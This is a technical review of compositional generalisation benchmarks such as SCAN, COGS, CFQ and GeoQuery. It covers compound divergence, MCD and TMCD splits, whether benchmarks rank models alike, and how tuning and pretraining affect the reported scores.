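Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022), in *Recursive Decoding*, examined the ordinary network's errors. In 72% of the test cases its answer had the right overall shape, such as walk, turn, walk. Most wrong answers just had too few steps. Setzler and colleagues kept the network but had it write one action at a time. A simulator carries out each action in the grid, and the network reads the updated grid before it writes the next one. After ten steps of a 20-step route, the agent then faces an ordinary 10-step problem.

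This raised accuracy on the length split from 2.1% to 84.4%. Setzler and colleagues list 2.1% as the best earlier score, but Kuo and colleagues' results by length imply an overall score of at least 53.67%. Their network also received a new view of the grid at every step, which may explain part of its success on long answers.

The change also helped with targets to the south-west, where accuracy rose to 43.6% provided that the agent's starting direction varied in training. It did not help with adverbs.

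LANE and least-to-most prompting had solved SCAN's length split in a similar way, by breaking a long problem into familiar steps. The idea also worked on gSCAN, but the systems did not transfer between the tasks, because Setzler and colleagues needed a simulator that updates the grid after every action and SCAN has no grid.

### Do the benchmarks rank models in the same order?

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) asked whether different tests of compositional generalisation rank models the same way. They compared 18 splits of four datasets: eight of SCAN, two of COGS, four of GeoQuery and four of Spider. These included random splits, length splits and splits that hold out words, query patterns or combinations of rules.

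They trained six models on each split. Three had no pretraining: an LSTM that reads the input in one direction, an LSTM that reads it in both, and a Transformer. T5 and the similar BART were pretrained. The sixth, Neural-BTG, combines a neural network with a parser and was the only one designed for compositional generalisation.

To compare two splits, they measured how similarly the splits ranked the models, using Kendall's rank correlation:

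τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

Six models form 15 pairs. If 12 of these pairs rank in the same order on two splits and 3 rank in the opposite order, τ is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The average across all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, which corresponds to agreement on about 61% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When Sun and colleagues compared runs of the same split with different random seeds, the average was 0.76, so they counted 0.7 or more as high agreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached that level.

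| Splits compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| both from data written by people | 0.54 |
| both from data generated by a program | 0.22 |
| one of each | 0.19 |
| same dataset, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the source of the data affects the ranking more than the kind of split, although 0.38 and 0.32 are close. They also checked whether very easy or very hard splits had distorted the results, and found almost no relation between average accuracy and agreement.

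The lower agreement for generated data than for human data may have more to do with SCAN than with generated data in general, because the generated data consist mostly of SCAN. Of the 45 pairs in the second row of the table, 44 include at least one SCAN split, as do 64 of the 80 pairs in the third row. COGS is also generated by a program, yet its rankings had the highest average agreement with those of the other datasets, at 0.36.

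SCAN's length split stands out even more, as its ranking of models was practically unrelated to those of the other length splits, with τ at 0.01 for COGS, 0.01 for Spider and −0.09 for GeoQuery. The other three rankings agreed with each other somewhat better, with τ between 0.23 and 0.54. The one-directional LSTM scored 15.3% on SCAN's length split and the Transformer scored 0%, but the Transformer was ahead by 3.5 points on GeoQuery's length split and 4.8 points on Spider's. Early stopping probably explains the Transformer's zero on SCAN, so SCAN's ranking partly reflects a weakness that mattered less on the other two datasets.

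Familiar words also affected the rankings. Sun and colleagues replaced words in some splits of SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery with meaningless strings, so that pretrained models could not benefit from earlier exposure to the words. Only the pretrained models' scores fell sharply. On GeoQuery and COGS, the new rankings still resembled the old ones, with τ between 0.54 and 0.69. On SCAN's "turn left" split, τ was only 0.23 to 0.29, although the task had the same structure as before.

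The study covered only six models, and it left out the parsers that solve SCAN because Sun and colleagues considered them too narrow. It therefore shows that SCAN is a poor guide to how general-purpose models compare on other datasets, but it does not test whether the systems that solved SCAN would work on those datasets.

### Newer language models on generated and human questions

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on generated and human-written data. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning with the simple reward. GeoQuery's template split tests models on query patterns that do not occur in training.

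| Split | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN length | 11.88 | 18.49 | 18.41 | 22.68 |
| SCAN "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 78.06 | 79.13 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.09 | 83.23 |
| CFQ MCD | 81.10 | 83.08 | 78.72 | 80.50 |
| GeoQuery template | 50.36 | 52.48 | 73.65 | 75.27 |
| GeoQuery length | 43.21 | 45.92 | 28.21 | 32.14 |

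SCAN's length split would have been a bad basis for choosing between the two models. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored 6.5 points higher than Llama there but 15 points lower on GeoQuery's length split, where people had written the questions. Reinforcement learning had a more consistent effect. It raised every score in the table, mostly by one to four points but by more for Llama on SCAN's length split.

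A cleaner comparison is difficult because questions written by people rarely come with the simpler questions they are built from. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) point out in *CompoST* that existing question sets contain few different combinations of the same building blocks, so nobody can tell whether a model has already seen everything it needs for a new question. They therefore generated their own questions about real people and places. One asks who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent, and two shorter questions together contain all of its parts.

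They prompted and fine-tuned language models of different sizes to write the matching database queries. They measured F<sub>1</sub>, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong results. As the training questions covered less and less of the test questions, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09. Even with all the necessary parts in the prompt, it did not exceed 0.57 on the easiest of the three datasets. So language models also had trouble with new combinations outside SCAN's tiny vocabulary. But a program wrote these questions as well, so the scores do not show how well such a test predicts performance on questions from people.

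### Improvements that carried over

The improvements that also worked on other tasks made few assumptions specific to SCAN. The clearest case among the systems that solved the length split is NQG, the parser that searches for the smallest grammar. Its search does not depend on SCAN's vocabulary or grammar, so it also worked on GeoQuery, where it learned rules that translate "towns" to `cities` and treat "names of x" as meaning the same as x.

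NQG could not parse many questions that people had written, so Shaw and colleagues combined it with T5, using T5's answer only when NQG had none. This works because NQG is often more accurate than T5 on the questions it can parse. The combination ranked first of five approaches on all eight tests across SCAN and GeoQuery, while T5 alone had an average rank of 2.9. Shaw and colleagues still consider the problem far from solved, and they too found that SCAN scores correlate poorly with scores on human-written data.

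Pretraining helped on CFQ as well as on SCAN's "jump" split. It raised the smallest T5 from 21.4% to 28.0% on CFQ's MCD splits, and the largest T5 reached 40.9%. Furrer and colleagues also shortened the output the model had to write. The question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" normally requires four clauses in the query, one for each pair of names. They had the model write `{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}` instead and expanded it afterwards. An ordinary Transformer improved clearly with this shorter output, much as prompted language models benefited from a shorthand on SCAN. The largest T5 gained only 1.2 points, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

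The evidence for relative positions is more mixed. Csordás and colleagues also tested their Transformers on datasets other than SCAN, and report that accuracy rose from 50% to 85% on PCFG SET's test of longer inputs and from 35% to 81% on COGS. But they had also changed how long they trained the networks and how they scaled the word representations, so the gains cannot all be attributed to relative positions.

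Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether a change that helps on SCAN also helps with translation. They gave a Transformer T5's relative positions and a gate that controls how much each attention layer contributes. Accuracy on SCAN's "jump" split rose from 3.4% to 43.0%. The modified network was no better than an ordinary one at translating German to English, which had plenty of training data. Its BLEU scores for Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less data, were 3.6% to 13.1% higher in relative terms.

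They also built a translation test that resembles the "jump" split. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In the training data, "response" occurred only with "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test contained "new response", and "new" comes before the noun. On 659 such sentences, the modified network included the right noun and adjective 14% more often than the ordinary one. The change thus helped with familiar words in new combinations, both in translation and in SCAN. It did not help with length, since both networks scored about 10% on SCAN's length split.

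## Can the difficulty of a split be measured instead of guessed?

Researchers chose the length split and SCAN's other original splits by intuition. They found out how hard a split was only by training networks on it, and often couldn't tell why the networks failed. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed compound divergence, a measure of how much the combinations of rules in the test set differ from those in the training set. It predicts accuracy well when the two sets differ mainly in their combinations of rules, but it underestimates how hard length splits are.

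### Atoms and compounds

The method works for datasets that a program generates from a fixed set of rules. Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom. In SCAN, the rules for "jump" and "twice" are both atoms. The rules used to build an example form a graph that shows which rules were applied to the results of others. A compound is a part of that graph, such as "twice" applied to "jump".

In their view, every atom in a good test set should also occur in training, and about as often, so that an unfamiliar word cannot explain a failure. The compounds should differ from those in training as much as possible.

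Suppose the training set is "walk twice" and "jump thrice", and the test set is "walk thrice" and "jump twice". Each of the four words makes up a quarter of both sets, but neither test pairing occurs in training. SCAN's "jump" split does not keep the atoms similar, because "jump" occurs in every test command but only on its own in training.

### How to calculate divergence

Suppose that compound k makes up a share p<sub>k</sub> of all compounds in the training set and a share q<sub>k</sub> of those in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap:

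C = Σ p<sub>k</sub><sup>a</sup> × q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−a</sup>

The divergence is 1 − C. If the shares are the same in both sets, C is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the sets have no compound in common, every term in C is 0 and the divergence is 1. Atom divergence uses the same formula with atoms in place of compounds.

The exponent a, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the frequencies in training matter. Keysers and colleagues use 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. To see the difference, take a test set with two compounds that each make up 50%, and a training set in which they make up 99% and 1%. With a = 0.1, the overlap is

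0.99<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup> + 0.01<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.535 + 0.338 = 0.873,

so the divergence is about 0.13. The table compares this with two other training sets.

| Shares in training | Divergence with a = 0.5 | Divergence with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With a = 0.1, making the second compound rare has little effect, but removing it more than triples the divergence. With a = 0.5, removing it changes little. As a approaches 0, the divergence approaches the share of the test set that consists of compounds missing from training.

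The low exponent suits compounds because the test is meant to use combinations that are new to the learner. Even a few training examples of "walk around left thrice" show the learner how the combination works, so it no longer has to work this out for itself. Atoms are meant to be equally familiar, so their frequencies should count for more.

However, a combination that is present but rare can be hard for a network. Eight examples of "around … thrice" were not enough for Csordás and colleagues' Transformers. Compound divergence with a = 0.1 barely distinguishes such a combination from a common one.

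Large compounds also contain smaller ones, so the same difference could be counted several times. To avoid this, Keysers and colleagues give a compound less weight the more often it occurs inside one particular larger compound. If it never occurs anywhere else, its weight is zero.

### How to build an MCD split

An MCD split is one with maximum compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Checking every possible split would take far too long, so Keysers and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step:

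1. Start with an empty training set and an empty test set, and pick the first example at random.
2. Add examples to the two sets in turn. Each time, choose the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets.
3. Now and then, remove an example, so that early choices do not trap the algorithm in a poor solution.

Each random start produces a different split, and researchers usually report an average over three. The splits use only half of the dataset, because leaving examples out makes it easier to separate the compounds. For SCAN, each split has about 8,000 commands for training and 1,000 for testing.

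Keysers and colleagues also created CFQ, the dataset of questions and database queries, to apply the method to more varied language. CFQ has 443 rules, compared with 38 in their version of SCAN. They print 20 random training questions and 20 random test questions from one of CFQ's MCD splits, and the two lists are hard to tell apart, whereas in a length split the difference is obvious.

### Measuring the hand-made splits

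Keysers and colleagues compared their MCD splits with four kinds of hand-made split. The table gives the results for SCAN. Its last column is the average answer length in training divided by the average in the test.

| Split | What is new in the test | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | nothing in particular | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.998 |
| output length | answers of more than 22 actions | 0.034 | 0.437 | 0.367 |
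| input length | commands of more than 8 words | 0.106 | 0.380 | 0.501 |
| output pattern | some patterns of actions | 0.003 | 0.221 | 1.081 |
| input pattern | some patterns of words | 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.993 |
| three MCD splits | combinations of rules | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 | 0.632–0.757 |

The pattern splits follow an idea that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed in 2018 for database queries. All examples with the same pattern go together into either the training set or the test set. JUMP JUMP and WALK WALK have the same output pattern because the particular action does not matter. For input patterns, the verbs are interchangeable, and so are "left" and "right", "around" and "opposite", and "twice" and "thrice".

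The hand-made splits all have much lower compound divergence than the MCD splits. Each holds back examples based on one visible property, so the training and test sets still share many combinations of rules.

The input-length split also changes the atoms. No SCAN command has more than nine words, so the split's test commands all have exactly nine. A nine-word command must contain "opposite" or "around" in both clauses, and "twice" or "thrice" in both. These words are much more common in the test set than in training, which explains the high atom divergence of 0.106.

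Counting patterns can miss an important gap in the training set. Keysers and colleagues found that the training set of the output-length split covers every input pattern in its test set. Even the construction missing from training counts as covered, because "walk around left thrice" has the same pattern as "walk opposite left twice". A rule-based measure can separate the two commands because "around" and "opposite" are different rules.

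The MCD splits also have a length effect, since their training answers are on average only 63% to 76% as long as their test answers. Large combinations of rules tend to produce long answers, so it is hard to keep combinations out of training without also keeping out some of the longer answers.

### Does compound divergence predict accuracy?

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks from scratch, five times on each split. One was a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on random and MCD splits.

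| Network | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 99.9 | 6.1 | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 1.1 | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | 99.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 18.9 |

They also built splits with compound divergences between these extremes, in steps of 0.1. As divergence rose, accuracy fell steadily on CFQ, but on SCAN it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell.

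On CFQ, a straight-line fit against compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R<sup>2</sup>). A fit against the ratios of input and output length accounted for only 11% to 22%. The comparison probably favours compound divergence, though, because most of the splits were built to vary it and few were built to vary length.

One example from Keysers and colleagues poses a difficulty similar to that of SCAN's missing construction. All three networks failed on "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set has 1,432 questions of the form "Did … [verb] and [verb] …?" and 909 that end in two names, but none that combine the two forms. The correct query needs four clauses to connect the two verbs with the two films. The incorrect query printed in the paper has only three of these and omits the one for editing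 M1.

In Keysers and colleagues' experiments, the gains from adding training data became small beyond about 80,000 CFQ examples or 6,000 SCAN examples. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) generated far more questions with nearly the same rules and trained Transformers on up to almost 900,000 of them. Even with that many, a compound divergence of 0.2 led to about ten times as many errors as a random split. At higher divergences, errors were still falling at the largest training sizes, so more data might have helped. They kept network size and the number of training steps fixed, so their results do not show what a larger network could do with the same data.

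Tsarkov and colleagues also added new rules to CFQ. Rules for new sentence constructions raised the error rate more than rules for new words and database properties did, even though the new words allowed a much larger range of questions. This fits the results on SCAN, where a pretrained model learned to use "jump" in new commands but had trouble with "around right".

### Length splits are harder than their divergence suggests

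The networks did worse on CFQ's output-length split than expected from its compound divergence of only 0.176. Keysers and colleagues suggest that the difference in length and the slightly higher atom divergence made the split harder.

SCAN's length split also has a much lower compound divergence than the MCD splits, yet both Transformers tested scored 0% on it. This is partly because a Transformer can end its output too soon even when every clause is familiar. Compound divergence measures which rules occur together, so it does not capture a tendency to stop after a fixed number of actions.

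The "jump" split is a different kind of exception, with an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit for an MCD split. Keysers and colleagues found that every older SCAN split with low accuracy despite low compound divergence also had a raised atom divergence. But atom divergence does not determine difficulty by itself, since networks do far better on the "turn left" split, which has almost the same value (0.07).

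### Splits of questions written by people

Nobody has a complete list of the rules behind questions that people write, so the original method does not apply to them. Shaw and colleagues adapted it to use only the outputs, which are usually queries in a formal language with a known structure. In GeoQuery, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms, and `longest(river)` is a compound. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split, where "target" means the output.

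To build one, they start with a random split and swap examples until every atom occurs in the training set. They then keep swapping pairs of examples between the two sets as long as this increases the compound divergence. The table shows how T5-base did on these and other splits.

| Split | GeoQuery, divergence | GeoQuery, accuracy | Spider, divergence | Spider, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.03 | 91.1% | 0.03 | 82.0% |
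| template (new query patterns) | 0.07 | 87.0% | 0.08 | 59.2% |
| length | 0.17 | 39.1% | 0.08 | 49.0% |
| TMCD | 0.19 | 54.3% | 0.18 | 60.9% |

The length splits were again harder than their divergence suggests. On both datasets, T5 did worst on the length split, although the TMCD split has a higher divergence. Shaw and colleagues found that T5's answers were rarely much longer than the longest answer in training. Unfamiliar atoms also made some of the splits harder. On Spider, 27.4% of the test examples in the length split contain an atom missing from training, compared with none in the TMCD split.

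TMCD splits control atoms less strictly than MCD splits do, because they only require each atom to appear in training at least once. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, 53% of T5's wrong answers were for questions whose correct query contains an atom that appears in only one training example. Some of these errors may therefore come from not learning an atom well enough, rather than from trouble combining familiar ones.

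### Measuring the difficulty of single examples

Compound divergence gives one number for a whole split, but some examples in a split are much harder than others. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of BART on many splits of five datasets. The four models were all correct or all wrong on 75% to 87% of the test examples. If each model's errors had fallen on random examples, all four would have agreed on only 16% to 57%. Difficulty therefore depends more on the example and the training data than on which of these models is used.

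Their explanation is that an example is hard if its query contains a small group of neighbouring symbols that never occurs in training. The smallest such group is a pair, such as the function `exists` directly inside `or`. An unfamiliar group is less of a problem if the training set contains a similar one. Two groups can count as similar if they differ in a single symbol, and the two symbols appear next to the same neighbours in training. The least familiar group then determines the score:

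easiness of an example = the lowest, over all its groups, of the highest similarity to any group in training.

For whole splits, this score predicted accuracy better than compound divergence did. On COVR, a dataset of program-generated questions, its correlation with accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.36 for compound divergence. On the program-generated questions in another dataset, Overnight, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60.

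Bogin and colleagues also used the idea to build splits. On COVR, the models averaged 19.7% when they held back a whole family of similar pairs and 92.6% when they left half of the family in training. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because they changed the training data on purpose and accuracy changed as predicted.

In their study, the length of an example predicted its difficulty no better than chance. This does not contradict the results on length splits, because their split was by query structure and did not systematically require longer answers in testing than in training.

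SCAN's missing construction would be a problem for their rule, however. "Twice" and "thrice" have the same neighbours in SCAN commands, and the standard training set contains "walk around left twice", so the rule would rate "walk around left thrice" as easy if we applied it to the commands. Most networks trained on the length split get that command wrong. The rule was designed for queries with a nested structure and tested on pretrained models, so it may not work for networks that have to learn the meaning of "thrice" from SCAN alone.

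### When higher divergence goes with better results

Moisio and colleagues found that training on more kinds of phrase helps networks generalise. They point out that this contradicts the finding that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises.

A split can become easier even as its compound divergence rises. Suppose we replace half of a training set with new kinds of phrase that never occur in the test. Every compound the two sets share becomes half as frequent in training. This multiplies the overlap C by 0.5<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 0.93, so a divergence of 0.50 rises to 0.53. But the added phrases can also help a network learn that different phrases follow the same rule, which compound divergence doesn't measure.

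Keysers and colleagues divided a fixed dataset in different ways, while Moisio and colleagues changed what the dataset contained. Compound divergence may therefore be a good guide to difficulty when comparing splits of the same data, but a poor one when comparing different training sets.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes another measure that also depends on what the training and test sets have in common. It counts "composition equivalences", roughly cases where different chains of string operations have the same effect. Accuracy was higher when a larger share of these equivalences occurred in both sets. On one of the paper's benchmarks, Transformers learned the training chains but stayed at 0% on new ones throughout training.

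### Scores on MCD splits since 2019

LANE and a parser by Shaw and colleagues solved SCAN's MCD splits in 2020, about a year after the splits appeared. These systems look for rules, so high compound divergence did not make SCAN hard for them. An MCD split keeps every rule about as common in training as in the test, which gives such systems plenty of examples of each rule. SCAN has only 38 rules, and a better way of dividing the commands cannot make up for such a small language.

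CFQ stayed difficult for longer. The table gives average accuracy on its three MCD splits. The scores from 2020 to 2022 come from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022).

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Universal Transformer | 18.9% |
| 2020 | HPD, with a decoder designed for such queries | 69.0% |
| 2021 | T5 with 3 billion parameters | 49.5% |
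| 2021 | the same, with a simpler output format | 83.9% |
| 2021 | LeAR, a network designed to learn a grammar | 90.9% |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002 with step-by-step prompts | 95.0% |
| 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B with reinforcement learning | 80.8% |
| 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning | 83.9% |

The two T5 rows show that difficulty also depends on how a model has to write its answers. The questions and the split were the same in both cases, but the simpler format raised accuracy by 34 points.

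Drozdov and colleagues got 95.0% by extending least-to-most prompting from SCAN to CFQ. The method needed several changes because CFQ's questions are harder to break into parts. The right translation of "a art director" in CFQ depends on the rest of the question, whereas "jump left" has the same translation in every SCAN command. The task also required more knowledge than would fit in a single prompt.

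Drozdov and colleagues therefore wrote a series of prompts that had the model identify the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases of each question. A program used this analysis to pick between 4 and 35 relevant examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions. The model answered a sequence of simpler questions before the full one. They also replaced Freebase's codes with readable names and removed redundant clauses from the queries.

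This extra help mattered less than it had on SCAN. On 500 test questions from the first MCD split, the full method scored 94.4%, chain-of-thought prompts scored 87.2%, and prompts with plain examples scored 80.8%. On SCAN's length split, the same model scored below 17% without the stage that breaks commands into parts. But the plain prompts on CFQ had some help, since a program chose examples with similar words and the final answer was a vote among 16 attempts.

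The 2026 scores come from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They are lower than the best score from 2022, but both models are small and date from 2024, and neither had a prompt that broke the questions into parts, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could do. Llama did far better on CFQ's MCD splits than on SCAN's length split, even though compound divergence would suggest that the CFQ splits are harder. It is about 0.70 for the CFQ splits and 0.437 for the SCAN split.

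Llama's scores also differed widely between the three CFQ splits, at 91.0%, 74.9% and 77.4% after fine-tuning. The splits have almost the same compound divergence (0.694, 0.713 and 0.704), so something else must make the first one easier.

Researchers still used both kinds of split in 2025. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) treats the length and MCD splits as its harder SCAN tests. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) uses GeoQuery's TMCD splits and ten COVR splits that hold back local structures. It reports each split separately, since an average would hide differences like those between Llama's three scores.

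## How should a test of generalisation be chosen and read?

Compound divergence measures one difference between a training set and a test set. Scores on SCAN's length split also depended on differences that nobody measured at first, and on what each system received besides the training commands. Most of these are easy to check. The six checks below suit any test that trains a model on short or simple examples and evaluates it on longer or more complex ones.

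1. List what the test contains that the training set lacks, and count how often each item occurs in both. On SCAN this takes a page of arithmetic, which would have revealed the missing construction before anyone trained a network. The counts matter because an item can be present but too rare to learn from.
2. Vary the cutoff. If length is the only difficulty, a slightly higher cutoff should change the score only slightly. One of Csordás and colleagues' networks went from 12% to 100% as the cutoff rose from 24 to 26 actions, so something besides length must have changed in between.
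3. Score stopping and content separately. A model that stops too soon needs a different remedy from one that writes the wrong actions. Supplying the correct length separates the two only partly, so a researcher should also count the wrong answers that are correct up to the point where they stop. Formatting is a further source of errors. Sun and colleagues found answers that differed from the reference only in spacing, and corrected for this before scoring.
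4. Report accuracy at each length, next to the number of test examples and the share that contain an item from the first check. An average over 24 to 48 actions hides whether accuracy declines steadily or drops at one point, and a drop can coincide with a change in the kind of command.
5. Record everything a system receives besides the training examples. This includes pretraining, rules, worked examples, intermediate steps, a shorthand for the answers, and any program that rewrites the input or the output. Several systems scored near 100% on SCAN with very different amounts of help, so equal scores did not mean equal abilities.
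6. Use more than one dataset, include one that people wrote, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Different tests of compositional generalisation often rank the same models differently. Agreement is not proof of a shared ability either, since many of the highest agreements that Sun and colleagues found were between a random split and a compositional one.

The first check should cover a test's outputs as well as its inputs. In COGS, a dataset of sentences and their logical forms, the answer to "Emma liked the hedgehog" contains `hedgehog(x3)` and `like.agent(x1, Emma)`. The numbers are word positions in the sentence, counted from zero. A sentence longer than any in training therefore needs numbers that the network has never had to write, whatever else is new about it. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that details of the logical forms that are irrelevant to meaning influence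 scores on COGS, including on tests that look impossible for current models.

More training examples help with some kinds of generalisation more than others. In *COGS* (2020), which introduced the dataset, Kim and Linzen raised the number of training examples for each held-back word from one to 100. Accuracy improved on tests that put a known word in a new role, but not on tests with new sentence structures. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare a COGS task that models usually solve with one on which no current model makes progress. They argue that the gap reflects deep properties of the tasks, so one average over both would be hard to interpret.

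### Which examples should researchers use to choose the settings?

Before the final test, researchers have to choose the learning rate, the number of layers and the length of training. They need examples on which to compare the candidate settings, and they disagree about where those examples should come from.

Keysers and colleagues recommend tuning on a random split. If the tuning examples have the same distribution as the test, the chosen settings carry information about the test, even though the network never trains on a test example. They distinguish between a model that faces an unknown test distribution and an architecture that faces a known one. A model here is a finished network, while an architecture is a design that people can adjust and retrain for each purpose. Tuning an architecture for a particular shift therefore measures whether it can be made to generalise in that one way.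 They tuned three networks on a random split of CFQ, the dataset of database questions, and kept those settings for every other split of CFQ and SCAN.

Csordás and colleagues object that a random split cannot separate good settings from bad ones, because almost any reasonable network scores close to 100% on it. The table shows Transformers that differ only in how they scale the lists of numbers that represent words and positions before adding them. PCFG SET is the dataset of string operations, whose generalisation test uses longer inputs.

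| Dataset | Scaling | Random split | Generalisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | word numbers enlarged | 100% | 78% |
| COGS | none | 100% | 62% |
| COGS | position numbers reduced | 100% | 80% |
| PCFG SET | word numbers enlarged | 92% | 47% |
| PCFG SET | none | 97% | 63% |
| PCFG SET | position numbers reduced | 96% | 65% |

On COGS, a researcher with only the random split would have no reason to prefer 80% to 62%.

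The length of training mattered even more. Kim and Linzen used early stopping, which ends training once results on a set of ordinary examples stop improving, and their Transformer scored 35% on the generalisation test. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, the score rose to 65%. With their own settings and a fixed 50,000 training steps, their best network reached 81%. Results on the ordinary examples had levelled off early, while accuracy on the generalisation test was still rising. In some runs, early stopping would have selected a network with less than half the accuracy reached by the end of training.

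They also warn against choosing a network by its loss, the penalty for giving correct tokens a low probability. On one of CFQ's MCD splits, accuracy and loss on the test distribution both rose during training. This can happen when a network gets more answers right but becomes very confident in its remaining wrong answers.

Their remedy is to give every dataset a separate validation set for generalisation, easier than the test but with the same kind of shift. For length, this could mean tuning on moderately long examples and testing on the longest. The simplest version would work badly on SCAN. Suppose a researcher kept the standard training set, tuned on the 784 commands that need 24 or 25 actions, and tested on the remaining 3,136. About 74% of the tuning commands contain only familiar clauses, but only 6% of the test commands do, so the researcher would mostly be tuning for a problem that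 is rare in the test.

A better validation set is available inside the training set. Of the 16,990 training commands, 13,838 need up to 15 actions and 3,152 need 16 to 22. A researcher could train on the shorter group, choose settings on the longer one, and then retrain on both. About two thirds of the longer group contain a verb with "around left twice" or "around right twice", which needs 16 actions and so never occurs in the shorter group. Like the real test, this validation set has longer answers and a construction missing from training, but it uses no test commands.

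By Keysers and colleagues' distinction, this would still measure an architecture that its users had prepared for a known shift. The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things:

| Settings chosen on | What the test score then measures |
|---|---|
| a random split | how well a network generalises when nobody prepared it for the shift |
| a milder version of the same shift | how well the design can do when its users know what kind of shift to expect |
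| the test itself | the best result the design can reach, including some luck |

Random-split tuning is the right choice for predicting how a network will handle unexpected inputs. But when many settings tie at 100%, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a low test score may reflect that choice more than the network's design. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, avoided early stopping without using the generalisation test by training for a fixed 300,000 steps, long enough for near-perfect accuracy on ordinary examples. Researchers with the resources should report scores under both kinds of tuning, since the gap shows how much the results depend on the settings.

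### What counts as unseen after pretraining?

If a network is trained from scratch, a researcher can compare the test with the training set and list exactly what is new. For a pretrained model, this comparison is not enough, because the pretraining data may include SCAN itself, which has been public since 2017. Even if it does not, it certainly includes ordinary sentences that use SCAN's words.

COGS was designed to control where certain words occur. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only once in training, as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as an object. The design resembles experiments in which psychologists teach people made-up words that they cannot have seen before. But "hedgehog" is a real word, and it must appear as an object many times in T5's pretraining text.

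Kim and colleagues therefore replaced 21 such words in two ways and fine-tuned T5-base on each version. One version used made-up strings such as "bahufowu", which they had checked did not occur in T5's pretraining text. The other used new tokens, whose embeddings started at random values. They also ran a control test with the replaced words in familiar roles, such as "the bahufowu" as a subject. The table gives the accuracy on the whole generalisation test, on the part that puts known words in new roles, and on the control test. The ranges cover four kinds of made-up string.

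| Replaced words | Whole test | Words in new roles | Words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| made-up strings | 64.2–69.2% | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% |
| new tokens | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier results overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, but the figures for made-up strings support a weaker conclusion. T5 did no better when the strings appeared in familiar roles than in new ones, so most of the drop seems to come from trouble with strange words rather than new combinations.

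The new tokens gave the opposite pattern. T5 handled them fairly well in familiar roles but failed in new ones. It could write the tokens, since about 97% of its answers on words in new roles contained at least one. But this test may understate how well pretrained models generalise. With new tokens, a smaller T5 scored 74.9% without any pretraining and 27.9% with full pretraining. The random numbers that represent the new tokens may fit badly among thousands of pretrained ones, a problem that a network trained from scratch does not have. The original 83.3% is probably too high as a measure of generalisation to new words, and 32.3% is better read as a lower bound.

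Pretraining has benefits beyond making words familiar. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, did better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. These models would have had little practice with English phrases like "jump twice". Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse, so the pretraining data must have something in common with the task.

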